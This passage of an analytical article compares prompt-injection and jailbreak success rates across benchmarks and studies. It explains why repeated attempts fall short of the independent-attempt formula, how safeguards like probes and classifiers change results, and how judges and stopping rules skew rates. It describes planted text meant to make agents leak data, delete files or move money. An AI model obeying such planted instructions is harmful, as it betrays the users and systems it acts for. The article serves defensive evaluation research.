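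Part of the reason for Fable 5's low score under search is that it often returned no text. It returned text for only 56.1% of the attempts in the search and persuasion attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got an answer, the search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco takes this to mean that Fable 5 is hardly more resistant when it answers. That fairly describes its answers, but an empty reply protects people as well as a refusal does. The three models also answered different requests, so their success rates aren't strictly comparable.

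In both attacks with feedback, the attacker was looking for one message that works. The successes therefore show persistence and not input chains.

### Why a hundred attempts fall short of 99%

The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives a success rate far above the 63.0% measured for a hundred attempts on Claude Opus 4.5.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the measured rates to a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that organises attack competitions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, thousands of people had attacked various models in an online arena, and Gray Swan selected the attacks that worked on several of them. It measured how often at least one attack succeeded within one, ten and a hundred attempts. The benchmark covers tool-using agents in general; Anthropic tested coding separately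 and found much lower rates.

The formula goes wrong because the scenarios differ. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance per attempt in scenario *i*, and suppose there are *n* scenarios. The share that attackers break within *k* attempts is then

1 − (1/*n*) · Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*.

This equals the simple formula only if all the *p*ᵢ are the same. Otherwise it is lower for any k above one, because extra attempts are wasted on scenarios that are easy to break, where the first few attempts already succeed, and on scenarios that are nearly impossible to break.

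The measurements come close to a simple case in which 63% of the scenarios can be broken, each with a 7.46% chance per attempt, and the other 37% cannot be broken.

| Attempts | All scenarios alike | 63% breakable, 37% not | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 34.0% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The two assumptions are set to match the first and last rows, so only the middle row tests them. Other mixtures would fit too. The fit also doesn't prove that more than a third of the scenarios are safe. If each attempt in those scenarios had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, a hundred attempts would break only 1% of them, too few to notice, but a thousand would break nearly 10%.

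Tests of Claude Opus 5 show the same unevenness directly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its screen. When the model reasoned before acting, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. All of them were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about nine scenarios.

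A company that relied on the 0.54% average would badly underestimate its risk if its use resembled the weak scenario, and overestimate it if its use resembled the others.

The simple formula doesn't give an upper limit, since an attacker who learns from failures can raise the chance of success with each attempt. In the tests so far, though, differences between scenarios have outweighed this effect. Against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, an adaptive attacker succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. If each attempt had independently had a 0.3% chance, the figure for 200 would have been about 45%.

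### Claude Opus 5 and its rivals

By July 2026, recent Claude models did so well on Gray Swan's older benchmark that it no longer distinguished between them, and Anthropic replaced it. Gray Swan had built the replacement with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI companies. It has 28 scenarios in which planted text is meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money. The agents write code, use tools or operate a computer screen. The organisers removed duplicates from the attacks that competitors had found and kept 1,130 that worked on many models.

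| Model | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5, 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, those rates would rise to about 3%, 7% and 38% within fifteen attempts, so all three models again did better than the simple formula predicts.

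The gap between Opus 5 and the OpenAI models is too wide to be sampling error, but the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is less certain. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once and counted equally, 0.2% would be two or three successes and 0.5% would be five or six.

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some. If anything, this difference puts Claude at a disadvantage. Anthropic also left Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the direct comparison because some of the attacks had been developed against it, and a model does worse against attacks designed for it.

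No one designed these attacks for Opus 5, so the benchmark measures how well existing attacks carry over to a new model. That matters for an email sent to thousands of people, but less for an attacker who studies one target. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, sees the results as a sign that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks, but thinks preventing prompt injection in general is impossible. The scores support the first claim, but results from a fixed list of attacks can't show whether the second is true.

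### The model alone and the model with safeguards

The figures above mostly describe a model without the safeguards that surround it in the products people use. Anthropic's browser test for Opus 5 covers the model with and without safeguards. It has 129 scenarios attacked by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts allowed per scenario. The safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, combine probes that look for planted instructions in what the model reads with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

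| Model, reasoning before it acts | Attempts that succeeded, model alone | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |

When the models were tested alone, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 about 30 times as often as against Sonnet 5, but with auto mode on there was no meaningful difference. Comparing products by the results for the models alone would therefore give the wrong idea of the risk users face. The results with auto mode on, in turn, reveal very little about the models themselves. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 with auto mode on. This is a strong result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios.

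Safeguards helped less in other tests. When Opus 5 wrote code, probes reduced successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4 out of 40. For Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts barely changed, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. This increase was presumably chance, since a check on incoming text can hardly make a model easier to attack.

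VentureBeat reports an even wider spread for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had resisted every attack in Anthropic's computer-use test when it reasoned first, and Anthropic said then that it would develop stronger attacks. Part of the apparent decline in resistance between the two models may therefore be due to stronger attacks.

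None of these tests included a reference monitor, which would come on top of both columns and which researchers have so far tested separately.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A success rate counts answers but doesn't measure their quality. Defenders had some reason to hope the answers would be poor, because a complicated disguise can make a model worse at answering the question inside it. Researchers call this loss of ability a "jailbreak tax".

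In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). They gave Claude models five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology, with and without each of 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its score on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%.

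These losses are relative, so a model that falls from 60% correct to 40% has lost a third of its score, or 20 percentage points. In percentage points, Haiku 4.5 lost 20.4 and Opus 4.6 lost 7.1, so the difference between the two models is real but not quite as large as it looks from the relative losses.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right for questions with short answers. A multiple-choice test can't measure how well a jailbroken model would guide someone through weeks of practical work, where small errors add up. But the models that could do the most harm also tend to lose the least capability when jailbroken.

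### Rates from different studies can't be ranked

In Anthropic's table, GPT-5.6 Sol is the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. OpenAI's own tests rank them in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for planted instructions of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The two rankings could both be correct, because OpenAI used different attacks in different environments and counted single attempts, while Anthropic's table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The three models' rates are also close together in OpenAI's tests, so a slightly different mix of attacks might reorder them.

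Studies differ even in what they count as one attack.

| Study | What counts as one case | Who decides that it succeeded | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugnot and colleagues | A rewritten request | Two classifiers, for harm and for relevance | After one answer |
| Owiredu-Ashley | A conversation | Three models, by median score | At the first success or after ten rounds |
| Franco | A request under one kind of attack | Five models, four of which must agree | At success or when the search runs out |
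| Anthropic's browser test | An attempt, or a scenario | A program that checks whether the harmful action happened | After ten attempts |

Anthropic's red-teaming of its classifiers used another unit of success, a strategy that works on most of a set of forbidden questions. Finding one such strategy in 198,000 attempts can't be directly compared with a 5% success rate on single requests.

The rule for when an attacker stops can change the success rate per attempt several-fold, even if the model doesn't change. For example, an attacker might face two scenarios, one in which every attempt succeeds and one in which none does. If the attacker makes ten attempts in each, 10 of 20 succeed, or 50%. If the attacker moves on after the first success, they make one attempt in the first scenario and ten in the second, so 1 of 11 succeeds, or 9%. The share of scenarios broken is 50% in both cases.

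Results also depend on whether the attacker starts a new conversation after each failure. ADVERSA kept all earlier messages in context, and the models became firmer as suspicious messages accumulated. Starting a new conversation removes that history. Ten messages in one conversation are therefore a different test from one message in each of ten conversations, although both might be reported as "ten attempts". Turn limits affect the results too, since a study that stops at ten rounds can't count a success in the eleventh.

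The choice of judge may affect the reported success rate most. When Franco's five judges examined the same answers, the most lenient called 66.5% harmful and the strictest 20.0%. Some answers are hard to judge because they open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. In a sample that Franco read by hand, about a fifth of the answers that all five judges had called harmful did this, so anyone who reads only the first lines will miscount them.

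Franco kept every judge's verdict, so we can compare the ranking under different standards. The rates here combine the search and persuasion attacks.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8 is the weakest model when one judge is enough to count a chain as successful, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest under the stricter rules. Requiring all judges to agree cuts the success rate against Opus 4.8 to less than a seventh of its one-judge level. Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every row, however many judges must agree, but its lead depends on the requests, and it was the worst of the three when Franco looked only at misinformation.
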